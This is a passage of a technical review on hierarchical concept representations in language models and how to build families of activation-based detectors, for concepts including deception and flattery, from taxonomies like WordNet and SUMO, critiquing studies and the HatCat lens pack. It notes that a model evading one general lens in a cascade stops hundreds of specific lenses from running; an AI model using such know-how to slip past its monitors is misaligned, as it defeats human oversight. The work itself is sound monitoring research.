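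He then broke the nesting by splitting the words used to estimate the vectors. The right angle disappeared for the shuffled vectors and remained for the real ones. This is a better test because nesting alone can produce a right angle. For example, suppose a meaningless parent has 300 words, its child has 100 of them, and all the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long. If each concept's vector is the average of its words, the cosine between the parent and the difference is exactly 0. If the parent's vector comes from 300 other words instead, the cosine is −0.5. For real mammals, the cosine can stay near 0 because words that were missing from the *animal* estimate still get a full *animal* score. The corrected test therefore checks much the same thing as the held-out words did, which is whether a general detector extends to specific cases it has not seen.

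In their post, the critics also argued that opposites should point in opposite directions, but found that joy and sadness looked perpendicular. Park answers that they never estimated a vector for joy in their plot. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. That is much closer to perpendicular than to opposite, so the critics' description was roughly right. But Park and colleagues' theory doesn't predict that the vectors should be opposite, because a *joy* detector should score sad words at zero, like all other words without joy. The difference between the two vectors can be used as a single scale from sad to joyful.

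Park's reply is less convincing about a related result. Park and colleagues represent a choice between *mammal*, *bird*, *reptile* and *fish* as a shape with one corner per option, but the critics found that random categories form such shapes too. Park mainly defends how his team defined the vectors' lengths and acknowledges that the words are somewhat scattered around the corners.

### Words that occur together

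Even the results that survive these controls may not need a special mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's tree tend to appear near each other in text. *Tree* occurs with *plant* more often than with *organism*, for example. They measure this with

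M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur within a short distance of each other and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is zero when the words occur together only as often as chance predicts. On average, it falls off roughly exponentially with the number of links between the two words.

The older word2vec method, which gives each word a single vector, depends almost entirely on such statistics. Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on distance in a regular tree, and is positive but shrinks with distance, the main directions of variation among the word vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. They illustrate this with seven words: *organism*, its children *plant* and *animal*, and below these *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*. The first direction mostly reflects what all the words share. The second separates plants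 from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

The broad split comes first because words on the same side of it are related, so their contributions add up. With Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance), the plant–animal direction has a strength (eigenvalue) of about 2.7 and the bird–fish direction about 1.8.

They checked the prediction on many trees of up to 15 words each, sampled from WordNet. In both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors, the main directions matched the theory much better than they did after the words were randomly relabelled. They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and ran Park and colleagues' test on them. The parent's vector was again nearly perpendicular to the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, while shuffled parents gave clearly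 different values.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but that a model can acquire it from word statistics without any mechanism specific to hierarchies. That seems right for the result they reproduced, but it does not show that language models represent hierarchies only in this way. Their theory covers word2vec rather than the training of transformers, and they excluded ambiguous words, which a model can interpret only from context.

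The origin of the geometry affects which taxonomies are likely to work, though it may not otherwise matter much to someone who only wants an alarm. Animals suit the theory because texts about them mention related animals together. But words that occur together, such as *dog* and *leash*, aren't always the same kind of thing, so activations may follow topics as readily as is-a links. A taxonomy of deception might also group behaviors that rarely appear in the same passage, such as inventing a source and leaving out a side effect.

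### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

Output vectors belong to single tokens, but detectors usually read activations from the middle of the model, and names such as *Babe Ruth* take more than one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchies in mid-model activations, including those for multi-token names, across five domains: locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. The location tree uses part-of links (*Osaka* is part of *Japan*), so the location results don't strictly concern is-a relations.

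Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), fits a separate linear map for each level and each domain. One map goes from cities to countries and another from countries to regions. Each has the form

parent ≈ W·child + b,

where *child* is an activation at the last token of the child's name and *parent* is the parent's activation at a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers read children at layer 12 and parents at layer 21. They don't fit W to pairs of activations by regression. Instead, they compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the child's activation alters the parent's, and average it over eight examples.

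They then invert the map by subtracting b from the activation for *Japan* and applying an approximate inverse of W. This gives a direction at layer 12 that activations for Japanese cities should share. To classify *Osaka*, they compute the inner product of its activation with each country's direction and choose the country with the largest result.

LHE can get a direction for a new parent from that parent's own activation, so the researchers could test it on parts of the tree they had not used to fit the maps. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. One baseline, a linear support vector machine (SVM), needs labelled examples of every parent, as ordinary classifiers do, so they added some of the test data to its training set. The other baseline averages the activations of a parent's children.

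Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They took a place that the model had assigned to India, subtracted the India direction from its activations at every layer, added the Japan direction, and counted a success if Japan became more probable than India. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the share of successful interventions under "causality".

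| Domain | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, SVM | Accuracy, LHE | Causality, averaging | Causality, SVM | Causality, LHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

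LHE beat an SVM that had an unfair advantage, which is good evidence that the maps capture something general about each level. But the accuracies are less impressive than they look, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. An accuracy of 0.68 for locations therefore means that the linear method failed on about a third of the relations the model got right.

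The causal results depend on the model and the prompt. In Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, LHE classified organisms well, but its intervention success rate on them was only 0.12, slightly below the 0.15 for simple averaging. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the multiple-choice prompt with a list of sentences such as *Osaka is part of Japan* raised the success rate on locations from 0.43 to 0.74 for averaging and from 0.62 to 0.83 for LHE. An intervention could also succeed while changing other parts of the output, which Park and colleagues' definition of a concept vector would not allow.

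### Subspaces and mistakes

Sakata and colleagues varied how many dimensions of an activation the linear maps could use. The scores peaked at around 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120. That is a small share of the space, but much more than a single direction for hierarchy. The maps may need this many dimensions partly because they have to distinguish many parents. The location tree, for example, has 263 nodes at the level above the cities.

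The directions that affect the output largely differ between domains, such as locations and persons. Maps from one domain often classified children in another fairly well, but interventions with them succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. A developer who has confirmed a hierarchy of places therefore can't assume that the same directions will work for a hierarchy of behaviors, even if a classifier seems to transfer.

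Sakata and colleagues also report that the different domains have a similar overall structure, which they call their main result. They describe the shape of each cloud of parent directions by the clusters and loops that form as points at increasing distances are connected. The average difference between these shapes was 1.88 for pairs of hierarchical domains and 4.87 for pairs of one hierarchical domain and one set of ordinary nouns.

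This comparison is uneven because the researchers passed the hierarchical points through the learned maps, averaged them and scaled them to the same length, but took the activations for the nouns directly from the model. Some of the gap may come from this processing. A fairer control would put nouns with arbitrary parents through the same steps, much as Park did with the shuffled vectors.

LHE classifies each level separately, so it can be right at one level and wrong at the next:

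| Item | Correct parents | Parents according to LHE |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa | Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa |
| Leping | China, Eastern Asia, Asia | India, Eastern Asia, Asia |
| Dolphin | Cetacea, Mammal | Cetacea, Fish |
| Information retrieval | Information systems, Computer science, Physical sciences | Information systems, Computer science, Social sciences |

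The mistake about Leping contradicts the taxonomy because India is not in Eastern Asia, and the mistake about the dolphin does too because Cetacea (whales and dolphins) are mammals. A program could therefore flag both without being given the right answers, but it could not determine from the contradiction alone which level to correct. The specific level is wrong for Leping and the general level is wrong for the dolphin, so always trusting the more general detector would correct the first case and make the second worse. The last row is less clearly a mistake about the world, because computer science belongs under the physical sciences only by that taxonomy's convention.

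### Detecting a place in a tree

LHE and the vectors of Park and colleagues identify named categories, such as *Japan* or *mammal*. Other probes are meant to recover only an item's position in a tree. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained one probe to predict an item's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root, and another to predict the number of links between two items.

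In their main experiment, the researchers give the model a drawing of a small binary tree with numbered nodes. One tree has 5 at the root, 0 and 3 below it, 6 and 2 below 0, and 4 and 1 below 3. If asked for the shortest route from 6 to 1, the model should write *6 0 5 3 1*. They shuffle the labels for every tree, so 5 might be the root in one prompt and a leaf in the next. A successful probe therefore can't have learned anything about the number 5. It would give two leaves at the same depth the same score, just as a depth probe for living things might score *terrier* and *oak* the same if they were equally far from the root.

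The researchers took the activations at the numbers in the model's final answer and compressed them to their ten main directions of variation. The depth probe is a linear regression on these ten values. The distance probe learns a matrix B that maps them to between two and five dimensions, where

distance between i and j ≈ ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖.

The idea comes from a 2019 probe for grammatical structure.

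In the best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained for step-by-step reasoning, the distance probe's mean squared error was about 0.40, or a typical error of 0.6 links in trees where the greatest distance is 4. The depth probe did less well. At its best layer, its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the true depth on test examples, accounting for about 13% of the variance. Both probes were more accurate when the model had solved the problem correctly.

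Dawes and colleagues then tested the probes, which they had trained on trees of depth 1 and 2, on trees of depth 3 and 4. The distance probe still tracked the true distances closely, although its absolute errors grew. The depth probe's correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers suggest that distance depends only on how two items relate, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

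A simpler explanation may be that the distance probe learned the position of each number in the answer, which would transfer easily to deeper trees. In the answer *6 0 5 3 1*, the numbers 6 and 3 are three links apart in the tree and also three places apart in the text. The two distances match for any two items on a shortest route, and half of the problems asked for a single shortest route. Depth has a less simple relationship to position, since it goes 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 along this route, and the depth probe transferred poorly. Dawes and colleagues compared their probes with versions trained on shuffled nodes, but shuffling also breaks the relationship with text position. A baseline that used only position would have shown whether position explains the result.

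To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers removed the six dimensions found by the probes and had the model solve the problems again. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they removed the six main directions of variation in the model's reasoning text, and by less than when they removed the six main directions among the answer activations. The probes' six dimensions lie within the space spanned by the ten main directions of the answer activations, which contains about 90% of the variation in those activations. Removing almost any six dimensions from that space might have had a similar effect. The researchers' random control drew on the entire activation space, so a comparison with six random dimensions from within the same ten would be more informative.

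The results are weaker outside artificial trees. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Dawes and colleagues had a language model decide which earlier steps each step of a solution depended on. The probes then predicted each step's place in the resulting graph.

| Model with 14 billion parameters | Correlation, distance | Correlation, depth | Accuracy lost, distance dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, random dimensions removed |
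|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.29 | 0.49 | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Chat model | 0.26 | 0.52 | 33.8 points | 6.2 points |

A correlation of 0.29 explains only about 8% of the variance. The figures for depth are better, but later steps in a solution tend to depend on longer chains of earlier steps, so position in the text could again account for part of them. The labels also contain the judging model's mistakes.

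On HiBench, a set of problems about explicit hierarchies, the depth probe reached a correlation of 0.91 and the distance probe 0.37, the reverse of the pattern in the deeper trees. Removing the probes' dimensions made the model fail nearly half of the common-ancestor problems it had solved before, but also solve about a third of those it had failed, so accuracy on these problems stayed at 40%.

H-probes therefore can't replace a set of concept detectors, because an output such as "two links below the root" doesn't show whether a text involves deception. Position could still help check named detectors if a probe could recover distances in the taxonomy itself. Nava and Wyart cite a 2026 study by Orhan and colleagues in which linear maps recovered WordNet distances from activations. But a wrong label can be at the same depth as the right one, so such a check would miss errors like *Fish* in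 place of *Mammal*.

### Testing a single link

A cascade needs each parent's detector to fire on the parent's descendants, but it does not need right angles or a depth probe. A developer can test this by training the *mammal* detector without any passages about dogs, then measuring how often it fires on passages about dogs and how often it fires on passages about birds or furniture. Park ran a similar test with the split word lists, but this one uses the layer and the kind of text on which the detector will run. A word-count baseline is useful here too, because passages about dogs share vocabulary with passages about other mammals.

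The test matters most for taxonomies of behavior, because most of the evidence for hierarchical structure comes from nouns, places, occupations and companies. Natarajan and colleagues found that a deception probe with more specific instructions detected lies told under pressure much better than their general probe, which gives some reason for caution. In a cascade, the general probe would have stopped the specific one from running on many of those lies.

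## Building a family of detectors from a taxonomy

A developer needs a definition and labelled examples for each detector, and also a taxonomy if she is building a thousand of them. The taxonomy determines which passages count as positive or negative for each concept and, in a cascade, whether a detector runs. People built the best-known taxonomies for other purposes, so some of their quirks cause detector errors.

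### Choosing the taxonomy

WordNet is the easiest source of several thousand concepts because it covers so much English vocabulary, but its links do not all support the same inferences. Gordon and Schubert, in *WordNet Hierarchy Axiomatization and the Mass–Count Distinction*, describe its hierarchy as precise enough to help with many language tasks but not yet formalised for general reasoning. They use features such as the distinction between count nouns (*dog*) and mass nouns (*gold*) to tell the different kinds of link apart. Building a detector family from WordNet requires an inference along every link, because a passage about a terrier counts as a positive example for every concept above *terrier*.

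SUMO is written in formal logic and mapped to WordNet's synonym sets, so its is-a links are probably more dependable. Its most general concepts are poor targets for detectors, though, because the top of SUMO divides everything into *Physical* and *Abstract*, and nearly every passage involves both.

A developer who cares about a few behaviors can write her own taxonomy. For example, she could use Natarajan and colleagues' 16 kinds of deception as the specific level and put *deception* above them. WordNet's words for deception reflect how English speakers talk about people, and models may deceive in different ways.

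Developers need to read the links in any taxonomy to check it, because formal conditions don't catch every mistake. In *A Survey of Hierarchical Classification Across Different Application Domains*, Silla and Freitas (2010) require is-a links to run in one direction, never to connect a class to itself, and to be transitive, so that if pines are evergreens and evergreens are trees, pines are trees. They note that part-of links can meet the same conditions. A taxonomy that puts *paw* under *dog* would therefore pass the formal test, even though a paw is a part of a dog and not a kind of dog.

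She can also combine sources, as HatCat does by adding its own safety concepts to SUMO and WordNet. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* describes another option, splitting a concept a model has already learned into finer ones without labelling new examples.

In a tree, each concept has one parent, but WordNet gives *dog* two, *canine* and *domestic animal*. *Dog* is two links below *animal* through *domestic animal* and seven through *canine*, with *vertebrate*, *mammal* and *carnivore* on the way, so it has no single level. A cascade also needs a rule for when the parents' detectors disagree. If each parent's detector fires on 95% of passages about dogs and the two miss independently, at least one fires on 99.75% of these passages, and both fire on about 90%. Running the *dog* detector when either parent's detector fires therefore misses fewer cases than requiring both, but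 takes more computation. Deleting a link to get a tree is simpler, but if *dog* no longer belongs under *domestic animal*, passages about dogs become negative examples for *domestic animal*.

Branches also differ in depth, so a concept at level 4 can be very specific in one branch and fairly general in another. Labels can stop at different depths too. If a labeller marks a passage only as *animal*, the passage might be about no particular kind of animal, or about a dog that she wasn't asked to identify. Silla and Freitas describe this problem for proteins, many of which biologists have classified only in general terms. A more specific prediction for such a protein may be correct even though nobody can confirm it yet.

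### Four ways to divide the work

Silla and Freitas distinguish four designs that use the hierarchy. Suppose a taxonomy has *animal* and *vehicle* at level 0, *mammal*, *bird*, *car* and *truck* at level 1, and *dog*, *cat*, *sparrow* and *owl* at level 2.

| Design | Classifiers needed | What each classifier decides |
|---|---|---|
| One per node | 10 | whether one concept is present |
| One per parent | 5, including one for the root | which of a concept's children is present |
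| One per level | 3 | which concept on that level is present |
| One for everything | 1 | which concepts in the whole taxonomy are present |

If each node has its own classifier, several can fire on the same passage, as they should for a story about a dog in a car. But the *dog* classifier can also fire when the *animal* classifier doesn't, even though every dog is an animal.

A developer can avoid such contradictions by training one classifier for each parent concept and running it only after the classifier above has chosen that concept. But such a classifier usually has to pick exactly one child. The classifier for *mammal* would label a pangolin a dog or a cat unless the developer added an option for neither. If an input contained both a dog and a car, the root classifier would have to choose between them.

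If each level of the taxonomy has its own classifier, the classifiers for deeper levels have to distinguish many concepts. Classifiers for different levels can also contradict each other, as they did for Leping and the dolphin in Sakata and colleagues' method.

A single classifier for all the concepts can be trained with the taxonomy built in, so that its outputs never contradict each other. It is usually smaller than all the separate classifiers combined. However, adding or correcting one concept generally means retraining the whole classifier.

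For concept detectors, one classifier per node in the taxonomy seems the best default. A developer can accept, reject or retrain the *flattery* detector without touching the others, and choose a different layer for each concept. Silla and Freitas describe a similar idea in which researchers tried several classification algorithms at each parent node and kept the one that did best on validation data.

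It is unclear which design is most accurate. Silla and Freitas reviewed the conclusions of several dozen papers and found that hierarchical methods usually beat flat classifiers, which ignore the taxonomy and predict only the most specific classes. This count probably overstates the advantage of hierarchical methods, because it relies on each paper's own conclusions and many of the papers proposed a new method. In one comparison on two biological datasets, classifiers for each parent did best on one dataset and a single global classifier did best on the other. In another comparison, a flat classifier made fewer errors than a hierarchical one, but its errors were more serious. None of these studies used a language model's activations.

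### Dog, cat and car

A *dog* detector needs example passages without dogs. The developer can draw them from every other concept in the taxonomy, including distant ones like *car*, or only from the siblings of *dog*, such as *cat*.

Suppose we train a probe for *dog* and draw 50 negatives at random from 7,268 other concepts, ten of which are siblings of *dog*. The chance that none of the 50 is about a sibling is about 93%. The probe can then separate dogs from cars and contracts by detecting animals, and it will probably fire on cats. If all 50 negatives are about siblings, the probe has to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, but its training doesn't determine how it scores a car.

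Researchers have tried several policies between these extremes. The table shows how Silla and Freitas's six policies would treat five passages when training the *dog* detector, assuming that *cat* is a sibling.

| Policy | Terrier | Dog, no breed given | Cat | Mammal, no kind given | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | negative | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Less exclusive | unused | positive | negative | negative | negative |
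| Less inclusive | positive | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Inclusive | positive | positive | negative | unused | negative |
| Siblings | positive | positive | negative | unused | unused |
| Exclusive siblings | unused | positive | negative | unused | unused |

The positive examples used to train a dog detector should clearly include terriers. Silla and Freitas report an experiment on protein functions in which the two policies that left out examples from subclasses scored 0.456 and 0.528 on the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. The less inclusive and inclusive policies, which kept those examples, scored 0.696 and 0.697.

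The choice between cats and cars is less clear. *A study on the selection of local training sets for hierarchical classification* (Metz, Freitas and colleagues, 2011) compared these six policies and two others on 13 datasets of glass samples, music and proteins. It used two kinds of classifier and two rules for how far down the tree a prediction must go, which made 52 comparisons. Sibling negatives gave the best score, or tied for it, in 37 comparisons, the inclusive policy in 31 and the less inclusive policy in 30. The differences between these three were not statistically significant, so Metz and colleagues recommend siblings because they require the fewest training examples.

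That recommendation holds for cascades but not for detectors that run on every passage. Metz and colleagues always classified from the top down, so a classifier trained on siblings received an item only if the level above had sent it down that branch. In half of the comparisons, the parent had to accept the item first. In the other half, every item had to reach the most specific level, so if all the classifiers on a level rejected an item, it went down the branch whose classifier rejected it least confidently. In either setup, a *dog* detector would rarely have to classify a car. The 13 datasets also cover only about four separate problems, because many of them describe the same items with different features.

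Metz and colleagues' two other policies used only hard negatives, those most similar to the positives, and did much worse. One was best or tied for best in 2 of the 52 comparisons, and the other in none. These policies also used no more negatives than positives, while the others had no such limit, so the results can't separate the effect of using hard negatives from the effect of having fewer examples.

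Sibling negatives need more careful labelling than distant ones. A passage written for *cat* is more likely to mention a dog than one written for *car*. Siblings can also overlap. If a taxonomy has both *dog* and *stray* under *domestic animal*, a passage about a stray dog is positive for both.

A mixture is probably safest. The developer could take half of the negatives from siblings and the rest from elsewhere, including ordinary text on which the parent's detector wrongly fired. In a cascade, these false alarms are the distant examples that the *dog* detector will have to reject.

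### Combining the scores

The right way to combine scores depends on which negatives the developer used. A *dog* detector trained and calibrated only on mammals estimates the probability of a dog given that the passage is about a mammal. If every detector works this way, the probabilities multiply down the path:

P(dog) = P(animal) × P(mammal | animal) × P(dog | mammal).

Multiplying 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gives about 0.50. A *dog* detector trained on all kinds of negatives already estimates P(dog), so multiplying its score by the *animal* and *mammal* scores would count the same uncertainty several times.

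Scores of this second kind should instead obey a limit, because a passage can't be more likely to involve a dog than a mammal. The developer can enforce this from the top down by replacing each child's score with the smaller of its own score and its parent's. She can also work from the bottom up and raise each parent's score to that of its highest-scoring child. The two methods give very different answers when a detector in the middle disagrees with its neighbours:

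| Detector | Raw score | Product along the path | Child limited by parent | Parent raised to child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *mammal* | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| *dog* | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first two methods report only an animal, while raising the parents reports a dog. Raising the parents gives the right answer if the *mammal* detector was wrong, but adds a second false alarm if the *dog* detector was wrong. Silla and Freitas describe more elaborate methods, such as treating the taxonomy as a network of probabilities and estimating all the labels together, which can take into account which detectors are usually right. The developer should keep the raw scores whichever method she uses, because a combined score hides the contradiction that showed something was wrong.

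Products also get smaller with depth. In an example from Silla and Freitas, a general class has a probability of 0.6 and its child 0.55. Both pass a threshold of 0.5 if the classifier checks them separately, but the child fails if the classifier multiplies the two, because 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. WordNet has two routes from *animal* to *dog*, one with two links and one with seven. If every link scores 0.9, the product is 0.81 along the shorter route and 0.48 along the longer one. Exact conditional probabilities would give the same product along both routes, so the difference comes from small errors that build up along the longer one.

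Capping a child concept's score at its parent's doesn't guarantee consistent alarms if the two have different thresholds. If the *mammal* detector fires above 0.5 and the *dog* detector fires above 0.3, a score of 0.4 for both sets off only the *dog* detector. The developer has to apply the taxonomy to the decisions as well as to the scores.

### What a cascade loses

Suppose a cascade has to reach a concept at the fourth level from the top, and each of the four detectors on the path fires on 95% of true cases. If they miss independently, the share of cases that reach the end and set off the last detector is

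0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

so 19% are lost, compared with 5% if the last detector ran on its own.

Independent misses are close to the worst case. The cascade would lose 20% if no two detectors missed the same passage, but only 5% if all four missed the same passages. Detectors for related concepts probably share some misses, so the cascade should catch between 81% and 95%. If the misses were independent, each detector would have to catch about 98.7% for the cascade to catch 95%.

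A parent detector's overall detection rate can hide a much lower rate for one of its children. Suppose the *mammal* detector fires on 98% of passages about land mammals but only 40% of those about whales and dolphins, and that one mammal passage in 20 is about a whale or dolphin. Its overall detection rate is still 95%, but the whale and dolphin detectors never run on most of the passages they are meant to detect. The developer therefore has to measure a parent's detection rate separately for each of its children.

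Silla and Freitas call the loss of true cases at a parent detector the "blocking problem" and list several remedies. The simplest is to lower the parent's threshold. The developer can keep a strict threshold for raising an alarm about mammals and use a looser one for deciding whether to run the detectors below. If the first three detectors pass 99% of true cases instead of 95%, about 92% pass every detector in the chain. However, more detectors then run on passages without the concept.

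Another remedy is to add classifiers that link a concept to its grandparent, so that the detectors can still find the concept in a passage that the parent's classifier rejects. This could help if *mammal* often misses passages about dogs that *animal* detects. It is harder when concepts have several parents, because each grandparent may need its own classifier.

A cascade can also reduce false alarms. A *dog* detector that catches 95% of dog tokens and fires on 1% of others has a precision of about 9% when only one token in 1,000 is about a dog. If it runs only after a *mammal* detector that fires on 95% of dog tokens and 5% of others, then in 100,000 tokens the two together catch about 90 of the 100 dog tokens and raise about 50 false alarms, for a precision of 64%. This again assumes independent errors. A token about a cat is more likely than one about a car to set off both detectors, so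 the real improvement would be smaller.

Whether to use a cascade depends on how much compute the detectors take. If the developer can run all of them on every token, she can still use the parents' scores to suppress false alarms, and she can see what each child detector reports even when its report is suppressed. If that takes too much compute, she can use a cascade and run the whole family on a small random sample of tokens to measure how many cases the cascade misses.

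### HatCat

HatCat, by Possum Hodgkin, uses one classifier for each node of a very large taxonomy. Its *Fractal Transparency Web* separates concept packs, which contain taxonomies, from lens packs, which contain trained classifiers. This division is sensible because many models can share a taxonomy, but each model needs classifiers trained on its own activations.

The concept pack *sumo-wordnet-v4* combines SUMO, WordNet and nine concepts of HatCat's own. It contains 7,269 concepts on five levels, which HatCat calls layers:

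| Level | Concepts | Average children per concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 56 | 19 |
| 2 | 1,037 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,069 | 2 |
| 4 | 4,102 | – |

The averages assume that each concept has one parent on the level directly above. The five most general concepts are *MindsAndAgents*, *CreatedThings*, *PhysicalWorld*, *LivingThings* and *Information*. It is easier to write examples for them than for SUMO's *Abstract*, but many passages involve most of them, so a cascade will not skip many detectors.

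The safety concepts include *SafetyMaskPersona*, for personas focused on compliance, and *FawnResponsePattern*, for appeasing behavior. Some would be very hard to label. HatCat describes *LockedInSilenceState* as the systematic suppression of reasoning, and a labeller can't tell from a passage which reasoning a model has suppressed. Labellers face the same problem when a definition of flattery depends on what the speaker believes, but with suppressed reasoning there may be nothing visible in the text to label instead.

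HatCat's *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1* is a pack of 7,947 lenses for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. HatCat trained it on a different concept pack, *first-light*, so the number of lenses doesn't match the 7,269 concepts above. The lenses are divided into layers 0 to 6, which seem to be levels of the taxonomy as well, although HatCat also uses *layer* for the model's layers.

Each lens is a small nonlinear network. It reduces the activation to 128 numbers, then to 64, and then to a single score. Gemma 3 4B's activations have 2,560 coordinates, so one lens has

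(2,560 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 336,129

parameters, and the whole pack has about 2.7 billion. At two bytes each, that comes to 5.3 billion bytes, or 5.0 GB if a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes, which fits HatCat's figure of about 5.1 GB. Linear probes for the same concepts would need 2,561 × 7,947 parameters, or about 20 million, and would take up 41 MB.

The lenses together have more than half as many parameters as the model they monitor, so running all of them on every token would increase computation by a similar proportion. HatCat's *The little model under the hat* claims that the system uses less than 1 GB of GPU memory, but only about 1,490 lenses of this size, or 19% of the pack, fit in 1 GB. Even with the weights compressed to four bits, the full pack would need 1.3 GB. If the lenses were kept in ordinary memory instead, reading all 5.3 GB at a typical 50 GB per second would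 take about a tenth of a second, four times HatCat's claimed delay of 25 milliseconds.

HatCat appears to run its lenses in a cascade, since *sumo-wordnet-v4* refers to "hierarchical lens loading". Suppose all five level-0 concepts fire on a token, followed by ten concepts on each of the next three levels. With the average numbers of children above, about 286 lenses run, or 4% of the total. Loading the 19 children of a level-1 concept means copying about 13 MB, which a modern GPU can do in roughly a millisecond. A delay of under 25 milliseconds is therefore plausible for a system that runs a small part of the family at a time. Under these limits, HatCat's description of every lens monitoring the activations as the model writes can't be literally true.

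A cascade also weakens one of HatCat's arguments for having many lenses, which is that a model can learn to evade one set of lenses but evasion gets harder as their number grows. In a cascade, a model that evades a single general lens can prevent hundreds of specific ones from loading. Linear probes would avoid this problem because all 7,947 fit easily in memory.

The extra parameters might be justified if the concepts needed nonlinear detectors, but HatCat does not compare its lenses with linear probes. Henry's linear probes were almost perfect on most concepts after training on 400 examples. A HatCat lens has 336,129 parameters and trains on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, so it could easily memorise them. Nonlinear lenses also have no single direction for steering, although HatCat reports steering with the same directions it uses for detection.

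The training set is the same size at every level. A level-0 concept in *sumo-wordnet-v4* has about 1,450 others below it on average, so fifty passages, each about one of these, would cover at most 3–4% of them. Yet the general lenses most need to work on unfamiliar cases, because when one misses, none of the lenses below it run. A developer with a fixed number of examples should probably use more of them at the top levels.

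According to HatCat, the model defines each concept in its own words. If the training texts resemble those definitions, a *Deception* lens will learn to detect discussions of deception. HatCat trained the pack on the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which Google had not yet trained to follow instructions. Further training weakened many of Duan's probes, so anyone using the lenses on the chat version should test them again first.

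HatCat tested each lens on 20 positives and 20 negatives. A lens that raised no false alarm on all 20 negatives could still have a false alarm rate of 14%. The pack's card lists no pass mark and no scores for individual concepts, so it is unclear whether HatCat rejected the lenses that did badly.

The card names the validation method "falloff" and describes it only as a test of generalisation across the model's layers. It doesn't state how many layers a lens must work on or how much accuracy it may lose. Henry found that a concept's direction can rotate a long way between layers, so a strict version of the test might reject good detectors. HatCat also uses "falloff" in steering, where it means that the intervention gets weaker in the surrounding layers.

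HatCat also does not specify the rule for loading child lenses. It does not state the parents' thresholds, whether a concept with two parents needs both to fire, or whether a newly loaded lens reads the activation that triggered its parent or waits for the next token. HatCat's website claims 94% suppression of concepts by steering but does not describe the test or define suppression. All the performance figures are HatCat's own. HatCat describes its code as open source and offers the lenses for download, so outsiders could measure the delay and memory use, but they couldn't check the 94% without knowing what HatCat measured.

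### Searching for a useful part of the taxonomy

HatCat trains a classifier for every concept in its pack, but most applications need far fewer. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) select 100 concepts by searching Wikipedia's category graph. They test the method on a six-layer sentence encoder, a small transformer that turns a sentence into a vector with 384 coordinates.

Their detectors need no labelled examples. They give the encoder a text that represents the concept, such as its name or definition, take the resulting activation and scale it to length 1. A passage's score for the concept is the dot product of its activation h with this vector ĉ. The search then favours concepts whose scores vary widely over a collection of texts:

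V(c) = Var(ĉ·h), gain(c, s) = V(s) − V(c),

where s is a subcategory of c. The algorithm starts at the top of the graph and keeps the subcategories whose gain exceeds a threshold. It next expands the category with the highest average gain over the subcategories it would keep. If *sports* has a variance of 0.010 and its subcategories have 0.014, 0.013 and 0.011, a threshold of 0.002 keeps the first two, and their average gain is 0.0035. When no category qualifies and the list is still too short, the algorithm lowers the threshold and continues.

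High variance means that a concept separates texts in the collection, but the search doesn't check whether another concept already separates them in the same way. In the published list for AG News, a collection of news articles, 32 of the 100 concepts have a form of the word *sport* in their names. Two of them, *Sports by decade* and *Sport by decade*, must have almost identical vectors. The list also includes *Sports venue logos* as a subcategory of *Sports venues*, although a logo is not a venue.

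Bidusa and Markovitch use the scores to change the model as well as to read it. They insert a step that reduces each activation to its 100 concept scores and reconstructs an activation from them, which discards everything the scores don't capture. They retrain the later layers to compensate. With one such step and concepts chosen for each dataset, the modified encoder's accuracy on AG News was 91.9%, compared with 91.6% for the original, and the two classified 95.9% of the texts the same way. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, both encoders had an accuracy of 90.8%.

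These results show that 100 scores can preserve enough information for the tasks, but not that the scores measure what their names suggest. One hundred random directions might have done nearly as well after retraining, and Bidusa and Markovitch don't report testing this. They did find that reducing the score for *Economy* in Yelp reviews made the model classify some complaints about prices as positive. They present this as a proof of concept, giving a few selected examples without measuring how often the intervention works or what else it changes.

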